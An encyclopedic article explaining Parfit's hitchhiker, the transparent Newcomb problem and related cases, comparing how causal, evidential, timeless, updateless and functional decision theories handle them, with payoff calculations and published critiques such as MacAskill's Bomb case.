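# Parfit's Hitchhiker and the Transparent Newcomb Problem

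## Newcomb's problem and what it means to choose without updating

Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what she wants and believes. Both raise the question of why an agent should give up money for a benefit she already has. In the first, devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only on seeing that he will pay afterwards, and the traveller is now safely in the city with his money still in his pocket. In the second, an agent can see a million dollars in front of her, which is there only because someone predicted that she would leave a further thousand behind. Paying the driver or leaving the thousand looks like a waste, but people who treat it as one, and whom others can read well enough, tend not to get the rescue or the million.

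Philosophers had been arguing about Newcomb's problem, a simpler version of these cases, since 1969. It also involves a predictor and money, but the agent chooses without seeing what the predictor did.

### The opaque box

The physicist William Newcomb invented the simpler problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted she would take only that box. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts. The predictor has since left, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

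| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act that gives the best expectation once she conditions on having done it. If she takes one box, the predictor very probably foresaw that, so she puts 99% on the million being there. If she takes both, she puts 1% on it. With dollars standing in for value, the sums are:

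- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for this result, because one-boxing has the higher expected value once the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner's column in *Scientific American*, printed Nozick's comments on a large batch of readers' letters, and many of those readers had worked out this cutoff.

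An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best expected effects, and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause. Her choice can't affect whether the box is full, because that was settled before she walked in, so she must use the same probability p that it is full for both acts. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. That is $1,000 more for every value of p, so she takes both boxes. Philosophers call this a dominance argument, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 whether the box is full or empty.

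A two-boxer who accepts the dominance argument believes he will end up with only $1,000, and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Nozick therefore thought it too simple to accuse two-boxers of trying to outwit the predictor, as many of the letter-writers did. Two-boxing is also a common view. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) repeats Nozick's 1969 remark that people "divide almost evenly" on the problem. The letter-writers were less evenly split. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up.

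In symbols, the two rules differ by one operator. Let V be the value of the outcome, a the act, and x what the agent observes before choosing.

- EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | x, a)
- CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(a), x)

E(V | …) is the expected value of V given whatever follows the bar. The evidential rule treats the act as evidence, so it updates the probability of everything correlated with the act, including the predictor's forecast. The *do*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting the act to a as if from outside, recomputing only what the act causally affects, and leaving everything else unchanged. The act doesn't causally affect the forecast, so the forecast doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the distinction to Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), who said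 that EDT measures an act's value as news and CDT measures its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants.

Both formulas contain x, which means that both kinds of agent update. They first revise their probabilities based on what they have seen, then compare acts.

Dominance arguments are sometimes plainly bad. The encyclopedia's entry opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she had better not study. But studying changes her chance of passing, and here CDT and EDT agree. Ignoring dominance can be just as bad. Nozick imagines a man who doesn't know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in one's middle thirties and also produces a bent for scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball, but he considers choosing baseball because becoming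 an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's career can't alter who his father was, yet EDT, taken at face value, supports baseball.

Much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether the opaque box is more like the exam or more like the gene. Causal decision theorists put it with the gene. Nozick leaned that way too, but he conceded that one can't settle a hard case merely by pointing at an easy one that resembles it, since whatever makes the hard case hard might also be a reason to decide it differently. Yudkowsky and Soares go through this gap. They discuss a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, which has the same structure as Nozick's gene, and argue that a lesion differs from a predictor in one relevant way: the predictor builds a model of how the agent reasons, and the lesion does no such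 thing. On their view a rational agent can smoke in the lesion case and still take one box in Newcomb's. (Refinements of EDT by Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey also get the smoking case right, but at the price of two-boxing. The EDT agent who walks off with the million is the standard one.)

### Policies

Both rules above compare acts. Someone could instead compare policies, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. Write f for a policy and f(x) for the action it assigns to observation x. An updateless agent does the following:

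- choose the f that maximises E(V | f), then carry out f(x)

The agent compares policies without using her observation. She uses it only afterwards, to look up the action that the best policy assigns to it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes an algorithm with these two stages. It scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, and then, on receiving an input, returns the output that the best mapping assigns to it.

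An agent who chooses without updating can still use evidence. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) gives an example. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, with a scoring rule that rewards accuracy. Suppose the first two balls are red. An ordinary Bayesian updates on this and says 3/8, since three of the eight remaining balls are red. The updateless agent also says 3/8, but without setting the probability of the other orders of drawing to zero. Her policy specifies what probability to state after two reds, and that choice affects her score only in the orders that begin with two reds. The third ball is red in three-eighths of those orders, so 3/8 is the best probability to state.

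The two methods give different answers when the agent's response to one observation affects what she gets if she observes something else. Dai's other example, known as counterfactual mugging, is such a case. Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory* credits it to Vladimir Nesov, a few months before Dai used it. The agent starts with $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks her for the $100. On tails, the predictor gives her $10,000 if she would have handed over the $100 on heads. If the predictor makes no mistakes, her final balance is as follows.

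| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Now the coin lands heads, and the agent sees it. If she updates, she gives heads a probability of 1, ignores the tails column, compares $0 with $100, and keeps her money. If she is updateless, she compares $5,050 with $100, picks the policy in the top row, and follows it by paying on heads.

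The agent knows the coin landed heads, and she would bet on it at any odds if the bet were a separate matter. That knowledge determines which line of her policy she carries out, but she doesn't use it to choose the policy. When she compares policies, she still gives the tails column a weight of one half. Most of the argument about the two cases is over whether this is wise or a refusal to face facts. The coin makes the cost easy to see, because the agent hands over $100 and, as things have turned out, gets nothing for it. Paying is the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect, as long as a disposition to pay raises the chance of the $10,000 by more than one percentage point.

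It matters that she scores the policy as a whole. Dai's original version considered only the best output for the input actually received, and Dai later found that this could go wrong. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with another coin. The agent sees how it landed and asks for either $10 or $20, but she gets nothing if a simulation shows that she would have asked for a different sum had it landed the other way. Suppose she works out her answer for heads alone and she is more than two-thirds sure that she would ask for $10 on tails. Then her best answer on heads is $10, and she can end up with the smaller sum. If she instead compares all four policies, she sees that asking for $20 either way pays $20, asking for $10 either way pays $10, and the mixed policies pay nothing.

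### TDT, UDT and FDT

Besides CDT and EDT, three more recent theories matter for the two cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketched timeless decision theory (TDT) in a 2009 post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and later developed it at length (Yudkowsky 2010). An agent who follows TDT chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision algorithm wherever anyone computes or predicts that output.

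In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before she made any observation. The theory goes back to a 2009 post by Dai, which did not yet use the name.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, an agent picks the best output of her decision function, taking into account everything that depends on that output. They illustrate this dependence with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 even though neither affects the other. In their view, an agent's choice and a good prediction of it are linked in the same way. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) analyse FDT as a combination of this logical notion of dependence with updatelessness.

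Agents who follow any of the three take one box in Newcomb's problem. This is very little evidence about updating, because an EDT agent, who updates on everything she sees, also takes one box. Before choosing, she sees $1,000 and a closed box, and she would see the same thing whether the closed box was full or empty. Her observation x therefore gives her no evidence about the forecast, and E(V | x, a) equals E(V | a). Since there is only one possible observation, a policy specifies only one act, and choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. Evidential agents therefore calculate the same expected values whether or not they update: $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

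CDT complicates this slightly. MacDermott and his co-authors also consider an updateless version of CDT, in which the agent imagines changing her decision rule, do(f), instead of only her act, do(a). She then takes one box even when the box is opaque, because the predictor's forecast depended on her rule and would change with it. Her answer differs from ordinary CDT's because she imagines changing something earlier, not because she sets aside an observation, since she had none.

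A case tests updating only if the agent learns something about the forecast before she acts. Nozick came close to such a case in his reply to the letters, where he imagined that the far side of the second box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week. He thought this would leave the agent's decision problem much the same, and for an EDT agent it does, because she doesn't know what the onlooker knows. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent looks into the box herself. In Parfit's desert case, the traveller can infer from his arrival in the city that the driver expected him to pay.

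## Parfit's hitchhiker: paying the driver after the rescue

### The original case

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used the case to test a view he called the Self-interest Theory, or S, which says that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. He wanted to know whether being purely self-interested could be bad for someone who never made a mistake about his own interests. His example therefore had to be someone who always does what is best for himself, given the options he has, and still does badly because of the kind of person he is. A thief who keeps getting caught would not work as an example, because he does badly through incompetence.

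Parfit's first example was Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. She would be happier if she worked less, but she could only bring herself to do that if she cared less, and then the work would bore her. The example assumes that happiness is what makes a life go well. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one most wants could reply that Kate's life is going well, since she most wants her books to be good. So Parfit added another example.

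A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He manages to stop the only other driver around, a stranger, and offers him a great reward for a lift home. He can't pay on the spot, so he promises to pay when they get there. But he is transparent, by which Parfit means that he can't deceive others, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He needn't be selfish, since he may love his family, in which case much of what is good for them is also good for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him than not paying. He therefore knows that he won't pay, and the stranger can tell, so the man spends the night in the desert. He would have got home if he had been trustworthy, that is, disposed to keep his promises even when doing so would be worse for him.

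Parfit considers the objection that the man could simply decide to keep the promise, since deciding to keep it would get him his lift. Parfit answers that the man can't. The man knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home and that he never does what is worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. In Parfit's words, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." If the man does decide to pay, he must believe that he will sometimes act against his own interests. Parfit also assumes that he would believe this only if it were true, in which case he is no longer the man in the example.

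That added assumption matters because the driver cares about what the man will do, whereas Parfit's transparency concerns what the man believes. Without the assumption, the man could sincerely believe that he would pay, get his lift, and discover at home that he was as self-interested as ever. He would still have been transparent, because he told no lie. The case therefore requires the man's belief about himself to be accurate as well as visible.

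### Later versions

In Parfit's version, the traveller is a motorist, not a hitchhiker, his life is not in danger, and the reward has no stated amount. Many of the details in later tellings come from Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. There the traveller is running out of water and will soon die. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studied the brief facial expressions that reveal lies, and he asks for $100 from a cash machine in the city. Both men are perfectly selfish. The traveller says yes, but the driver sees that he is lying and leaves. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the price to $1,000, make death as bad as losing $1,000,000, and give the driver 99% accuracy at detecting lies. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, keeps those sums but lowers the accuracy to 70%.

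The threat of death mainly makes the ride worth far more than the payment, which is less obvious when the traveller is weighing a great reward against one bad night. Making the driver selfish rules out help given out of kindness, which was possible with Parfit's stranger. It also gives the predictor an ordinary motive. Yudkowsky, in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (2016), contrasts the driver's understandable reasons with the strange experiments of the alien being in Newcomb's problem.

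A bigger change is that the driver relies on skill to tell whether the traveller will pay, whereas Parfit's traveller always gives himself away with a blush. Skill can vary, so one can ask how accurate the driver has to be before it makes sense to be someone who pays.

Parfit also asked a different question from Yudkowsky and Soares. He asked which disposition it would be better to have, and he did not think the answer made S fail in its own terms. They ask about an act, whether the agent should go to the cash machine and pay once she has reached the city. Someone could agree with Parfit that a trustworthy traveller does better and still think the agent should not pay.

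### Four travellers at the cash machine

In the version with a $1,000 payment and 99% accuracy, suppose being left behind is worth zero. A traveller who reaches the city has $1,000,000 if he keeps his money and $999,000 if he pays.

A traveller who follows CDT treats as fixed anything his payment can't affect. Nothing he does at the cash machine can put him back in the desert, so he compares $999,000 if he pays with $1,000,000 if he doesn't, and refuses to pay.

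A traveller who follows EDT arrives at the same two figures for a different reason. He is willing to count paying as evidence that he was rescued, but he can already see that he is in the city, so paying can't make him any more certain of it. All he learns from paying is that he is $1,000 poorer, so he refuses too.

CDT and EDT would recommend different choices if the traveller didn't know where he was. Suppose he faints after the driver has studied his face and wakes in the dark, unable to tell whether he is in the car or still in the desert. He can authorise a $1,000 payment that will go through only if the driver took him, and the driver was trying to predict this choice. This is Newcomb's problem with the opaque box again, so the CDT traveller declines and the EDT traveller authorises the payment. If the traveller saw the city lights before choosing, he would decline under either theory.

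In the desert, both travellers would love to be able to say yes honestly. Even the CDT traveller understands that a convincing yes would cause the driver to take him. But each can foresee that he will decide not to pay once he reaches the cash machine (Yudkowsky and Soares assume that both are clever enough for this), so his yes is a lie and the driver leaves him there. Not thinking ahead is unlikely to help, because the driver in Yudkowsky's 2016 version also asks whether the traveller has really thought through what he will do, and watches his face as he answers.

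A traveller who follows TDT knows he is in the city and pays anyway, because the driver's decision depended on the output of his algorithm. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, which explains why an FDT agent also pays, the traveller ran a model of his later decision while still talking to the driver, the result showed on his face, and the driver acted on it. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky describes the evaluation as surgery on a causal graph, a diagram of what depends on what. The traveller sets the output to "refuse" and recalculates everything downstream of it, including what he expected of himself in the desert, how his face looked and what the driver did. In that imagined case he very probably died. Although he knows he is in the city, he doesn't hold this fact fixed when he imagines refusing, because his output helped to settle it.

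This reasoning doesn't extend to every case where paying is the better policy. In the 2009 post, Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general theory on which an agent pays in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money after a coin has landed heads. The result of the coin toss doesn't depend on what the agent computes, so if she imagines a different output, the coin still shows heads and paying still gets her nothing.

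A traveller who follows UDT pays because, given the odds he faced in the desert, paying is a better policy than refusing. He doesn't have to work out whether his arrival depended on his choice.

He does have to leave his arrival in the city out of the comparison. MacDermott and colleagues warn that selecting a policy while still conditioning on one's observations won't have the desired effect. If the traveller takes it as given that he is in the city, the policy of refusing is worth $1,000,000 and the policy of paying is worth $999,000, the same figures that led the CDT and EDT travellers to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that an agent loses nothing by setting observations aside, because an agent who chooses among policies can still choose to act as though it had updated on everything if that is the best policy, while an agent who always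 updates can't always imitate the best policy.

### How accurate the driver has to be

Let p be the probability that the driver judges a traveller correctly, whether he is someone who would pay or someone who would refuse. From the desert, before the driver has decided, the two policies are worth:

- paying: p × $999,000
- refusing: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

With p at 99%, this gives:

| Policy | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver judges wrongly (1%) | Expected value |
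|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | $999,000 | $0 | $989,010 |
| Refuse in the city | $0 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The two policies have the same expected value when the driver's accuracy, p, is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,999,000, or about 0.50025, and paying does better at any higher accuracy. Topper's driver is 70% accurate, well above that threshold. Topper counts death as a loss, so refusing has an expected value of −$700,000 and paying has one of −$300,700. Counting being left behind as zero instead adds $1,000,000 to both, giving $300,000 and $699,300, and the difference between them stays the same.

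The threshold is this close to 50% only because the ride is worth so much more than the payment. If the ride is worth B and the payment is C, a disposition to pay does better when the driver's accuracy, p, exceeds B ÷ (2B − C). Suppose Parfit's motorist would give up to $1,000 to avoid a night in the desert, and the great reward is $900. The driver then has to be right more than about 91% of the time for a disposition to pay to do better.

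CDT and EDT travellers don't pay once they are in the city, however accurate the driver is. The driver's accuracy only affects how many of them get there, which is 1% with the more accurate driver and 30% with Topper's. Those who get there do better than anyone else, since they get the ride and keep the $1,000.

Using a single p also assumes that the driver is equally good at recognising both kinds of traveller, which may not be true. If a is the chance that the driver takes someone who would pay, and b the chance that the driver takes someone who would refuse, then paying is the better policy when a × $999,000 is more than b × $1,000,000. So a only has to be larger than b by about one part in a thousand. For example, a driver who takes 10% of those who would pay and 9% of those who would refuse leaves most honest people to die and can barely tell the two groups apart, yet the policy of paying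 is worth $99,900 and the policy of refusing $90,000. Yudkowsky makes the same point without the algebra, saying that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is enough if the traveller values the improvement in his odds at more than $1,000. If the driver takes everybody, a equals b, and paying just loses the traveller $1,000.

The calculation assumes that a and b differ because of what the traveller would actually do in the city. A driver might instead respond to a confident manner, or to a sincere intention that the traveller later drops. Refusing to pay would then not lower the traveller's chance of rescue, so it would be the better policy. How far the calculation applies to real promises therefore depends on how well people's faces predict what they will do hours later, a psychological question whose answer is stipulated in the thought experiment.

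The figures also leave out the usual reasons for paying a debt. If the driver could sue cheaply, or if the traveller would feel more than $1,000 worth of shame, paying would be better even after reaching the city. A CDT traveller would then pay, and could honestly say so in the desert. In Yudkowsky's 2016 version, the driver says that small claims court isn't worth the bother. In a footnote, Yudkowsky grants that the reader would keep the promise out of honesty, and asks whether an ideally selfish version of the reader would survive.

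Reputation is the hardest of these to set aside because being readable closely resembles having a reputation. Topper compares this with repeated games, in which players often give something up in one round so that others will trust them later. A CDT agent can do this, because cooperating now causes the later trust. The hitchhiker's plan to keep his money loses him the driver's trust in the same round, before he has cheated anyone. Paying in the city can't cause the driver to have trusted him in the desert, so a CDT traveller ignores that trust when he gets to the cash machine.

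## The transparent Newcomb problem: leaving a visible thousand dollars behind

The transparent Newcomb problem has the same payoff structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, but the agent makes no promise. As in Newcomb's problem, one box contains $1,000 and the other contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. Here, though, both boxes are transparent, and the agent sees that both are full before she chooses. The predictor put the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that she would leave the thousand behind if she saw both boxes full.

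MacDermott and colleagues trace the idea of visible contents to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a 1976 working paper published in 1978. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). The two credits are compatible, since MacDermott and colleagues also cite Drescher for the rule that ties the prediction to what the agent does when it sees one particular thing.

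### The wording of the rule

Some versions use a simpler rule, on which the predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) states the problem this way. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains why no predictor could follow this rule with every agent. An agent might be disposed to take both boxes if the second is full, but only the second if it is empty. If the predictor fills the second box, she takes both, so the predictor should have left it empty. If the predictor leaves it empty, she takes only that box, so the predictor should have filled it. The predictor can follow Drescher's rule with this agent. She would take both boxes if she saw that the second was full, so the predictor leaves it empty, and she takes only that box and gets nothing.

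MacDermott and his co-authors conclude more generally that a prediction should depend on the agent's policy rather than her act, because her act may depend on what she sees, and what she sees depends on the prediction.

### Why CDT and EDT agents take both boxes

An agent who follows CDT compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and takes both. An agent who follows EDT does the same, because she can already see the million, just as the EDT traveller could already see that he was in the city. If she imagines taking both, she concludes that the predictor made a mistake, and still believes the million is there. The predictor can foresee that either agent would take both boxes, so 99 times in 100 it leaves the second box empty.

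The EDT agent would therefore pay not to look. Suppose someone offers her a blindfold, and the predictor takes into account whether she will wear it. With the blindfold on, she faces the opaque problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. Without it she expects $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. A CDT agent would pay nothing, because she takes both boxes either way. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT. Economists usually hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something.

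That principle is most plausible when nobody else reacts to what the agent knows, but here the predictor does. People who bargain can also gain by making sure a message can't reach them. Still, the EDT agent would do just as well without the blindfold if she could look at the million and then act as she would have without looking, but her theory rules that out.

### How an FDT agent uses what she sees

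An FDT agent sees the million too, but leaves the thousand behind. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, her decision function has one output for the input "full" and another for the input "empty". When she sees a full box, she learns which output she is now choosing, but she compares her options using the same probabilities as before, so she still counts the cases in which the box is empty.

Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty. She compares two hypotheticals:

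- Her output on "full" is to take one box. With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills the box, and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 it wrongly leaves the box empty, and her other output takes over, which is worth q × $1,000. The total is $990,000 + q × $10.
- Her output on "full" is to take both. With probability 0.99 the predictor leaves the box empty, and she gets q × $1,000. With probability 0.01 it wrongly fills the box, and she gets $1,001,000. The total is $10,010 + q × $990.

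(The paper misprints the $10,010 as "$110,00".) Taking one box is better by at least $979,010, whatever q is. If she saw an empty box, she would be choosing her other output, which does not affect the prediction. Taking the thousand would then be $1,000 better than leaving it, so q is 1. The four possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected value |
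|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One box either way | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes either way | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The calculation assumes that the forecast depends on the agent's decision function. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that most ways of predicting people don't depend on it. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where the agent comes from, and an FDT agent would then take both boxes. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) treats the dependence as an assumption of Newcomb's problem. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) agrees with MacAskill that the FDT agent would take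 both boxes, but sees no harm in it, since her decision could not alter a forecast based on her nationality.

Schwarz finds the second hypothetical odd because the agent is supposed to be evaluating what happens if she takes two full boxes, but 99% of the weight falls on a case in which the second box is empty and she does no such thing. He points out that FDT agents sometimes rate an act entirely by scenarios in which nobody performs it. For example, they refuse to pay a blackmailer because refusers seldom get blackmailed. So he thinks FDT must be about what would happen if FDT gave a certain output, rather than what would happen if the agent performed the act. That requires supposing that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, and Schwarz says there is no good model of how to do this. If anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, then the second box would both be empty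 and contain a million. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the theory lacks an account of such suppositions.

### The same problem as the desert

Adding $1,000 to every outcome in the desert turns the hitchhiker's problem into this one.

| In the desert | Value | Plus $1,000 | With the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued, pays | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | Full, takes one |
| Rescued, refuses | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Full, takes both |
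| Left behind | $0 | $1,000 | Empty, takes the thousand |

The extra $1,000 is just the money the traveller had before he met the driver. Adding the same sum to every outcome can't change which policy is better. With a 99% accurate predictor, the policy of paying goes from $989,010 to $990,010, and the policy of refusing from $10,000 to $11,000. The accuracy at which the two policies break even stays at about 0.50025. (It is slightly higher in the opaque problem, at 0.5005, because a one-boxer whose opaque box turns out to be empty has already given up the thousand.)

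The two problems match only for agents who take the thousand when they see an empty box. The two policies that leave the thousand next to an empty box, which nobody who wants money would choose, have no counterpart in Parfit's Hitchhiker, because a traveller left in the desert has no decision to make.

Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two explanations. The first is that people may be swayed by how vividly they picture a death in the desert compared with a pile of money. The second is that a traveller who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved his life, whereas an agent who takes both boxes merely outwits a predictor. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

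The second explanation helps them less than they want. If a reader thinks that a debt to one's rescuer matters in itself, the payoffs differ for that reader, who can consistently judge the two cases differently. The cases are equivalent only for an agent who cares about nothing but the stated sums. A reader who accepts the equivalence for that agent could also make the two judgments consistent the other way, by deciding that the selfish traveller shouldn't pay.

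### What leaving the thousand shows about updating

An agent need not be updateless to leave the thousand behind. According to Arbital, a TDT agent also leaves it, even though she updates on what she sees. She reasons like the TDT traveller at the cash machine. She believes the box is full, but when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that box empty.

MacDermott and his co-authors seem to contradict this. They find that agents following a version of FDT that updates, which they call updateful FDT, take both boxes. The two kinds of agent differ in when they use the observation. The updateful FDT agent applies it inside each hypothetical, so the box is full whichever act she imagines. The TDT agent uses it to form her beliefs, but sets it aside when it conflicts with the hypothetical. Leaving the thousand therefore shows that an agent doesn't hold her observation fixed when she imagines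 acting otherwise, but not whether she would also set aside an observation unrelated to her own decision.

Counterfactual mugging does show this, because a TDT agent who has seen the coin land heads keeps her $100, while an updateless agent hands it over.

MacDermott and his co-authors analyze FDT as updatelessness plus a logical notion of causality, which helps to identify which part of the theory explains its choice. They compare the transparent boxes with a prisoner's dilemma between two agents who run the same source code. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

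| Theory | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Takes both | Cooperates |
| CDT | Takes both | Defects |
| Updateful FDT | Takes both | Cooperates |
| Updateless EDT | Takes one | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | Takes one | Defects |
| FDT | Takes one | Cooperates |

All three updateless agents leave the thousand, including the one who recognises only ordinary physical causes, because the predictor's forecast depended on her policy. The logical notion matters in the twin case, where changing one agent's policy has no physical effect on the other's. This somewhat weakens Schwarz's complaint about impossible suppositions. The complaint may be a serious problem for FDT, but someone can argue for leaving the thousand without supposing anything impossible, by considering what would have happened if the agent had been of a different kind. Schwarz himself suggests this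 supposition as an alternative.

Counterfactual mugging becomes harder to think about if the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* imagines a predictor that asks for money because the twentieth digit of pi is even, when neither party knew the digit in advance. Unlike a coin flip, the digit could never have turned out differently, so an updateless agent who pays is giving weight to something impossible.

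Another participant quotes a 2023 draft by Martín Soto on the difficulty this creates for the predictor. The predictor has to simulate the agent receiving a false report about the digit to find out how she would respond. But the simulated agent might work out the digit in her head and notice that the report is false. To prevent this, the predictor would have to falsify some of her arithmetic, and Soto sees no principled way to choose which part.

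### If the predictor never errs

Arbital deliberately makes the predictor fallible. If it were perfect, an agent who would take both full boxes would never see two full boxes, so the description "she sees the million and takes both" would be contradictory. An EDT agent couldn't evaluate taking both boxes, because she would have to condition on an event with probability zero.

*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* concludes that one of the assumptions must be relaxed before there is a choice to discuss. People usually relax the assumption that the agent is really facing a full box, and allow that the predictor may only be simulating her in front of one. A committed two-boxer then creates no contradiction, because the predictor shows the simulation a full box, the simulation takes both, and the real agent finds the second box empty. The post regards this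 reading as a convention that mathematics alone can't justify. It also denies that the agent might herself be the simulation, since a predictor may need to copy only the parts of her mind that make decisions.

Even a fallible predictor reveals information about its prediction by letting the agent see the boxes. Arbital describes a way to exploit this that Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota noticed. Suppose the agent has until evening to choose, and she resolves to take one box if and only if the stock market rises that day. A full box then means that the predictor expects the market to rise, so she can borrow heavily and bet on it, which could easily earn her more than the million.

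### Bomb

MacAskill's main objection is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right. Otherwise, it left that box empty. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It also wrote in a note that it expected her to take Right and so put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

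CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left and burns to death. Her reasoning is the same as with the boxes of money. A policy of taking Right costs $100 every time, while taking Left is free except in one case in a trillion trillion, when she dies. Unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion, Left is the better policy.

MacAskill thinks this breaks Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her most. He thinks any decision theory should respect it. Leaving a visible thousand dollars behind also breaks the principle, as does paying the driver, but those agents lose only $1,000, while the agent in Bomb dies horribly.

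A commenter on MacAskill's post noticed that his version of the case doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, an updateless agent can avoid harm by adopting the policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) closes this gap by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, just as Drescher's rule does for the transparent boxes. With this change, the FDT agent does burn.

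Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, accepts the verdict but denies that it is bizarre. He argues that a decision problem should come with a definite account of how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge an agent by how well her policy does across everything that account makes possible. By that standard, taking Left is the best policy. MacAskill had objected that judging by prior expectations gives silly results in ordinary life. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tasted both and preferred hummus, would have to keep choosing avocado. Demski answers that the best policy, judged in advance, is to choose whichever one she turns out to like. This answers the sandwich objection but doesn't resolve the bomb case, where the best policy differs from the best act given what the agent knows.

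Some defenders reply that the agent can't be sure she isn't the simulation, and that if she is, taking Left would save the real agent $100. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects this in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), arguing that one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent knows she isn't it, and that a selfish simulation wouldn't care about the real agent's $100 anyway.

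He adds a case in which everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes a person only if it expects her to cut off her own leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. An FDT agent who has been awake for thirty years cuts off her leg. The case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, but the sacrifice is much greater and there is no one to thank, so it will trouble readers who would pay the driver mainly out of gratitude.

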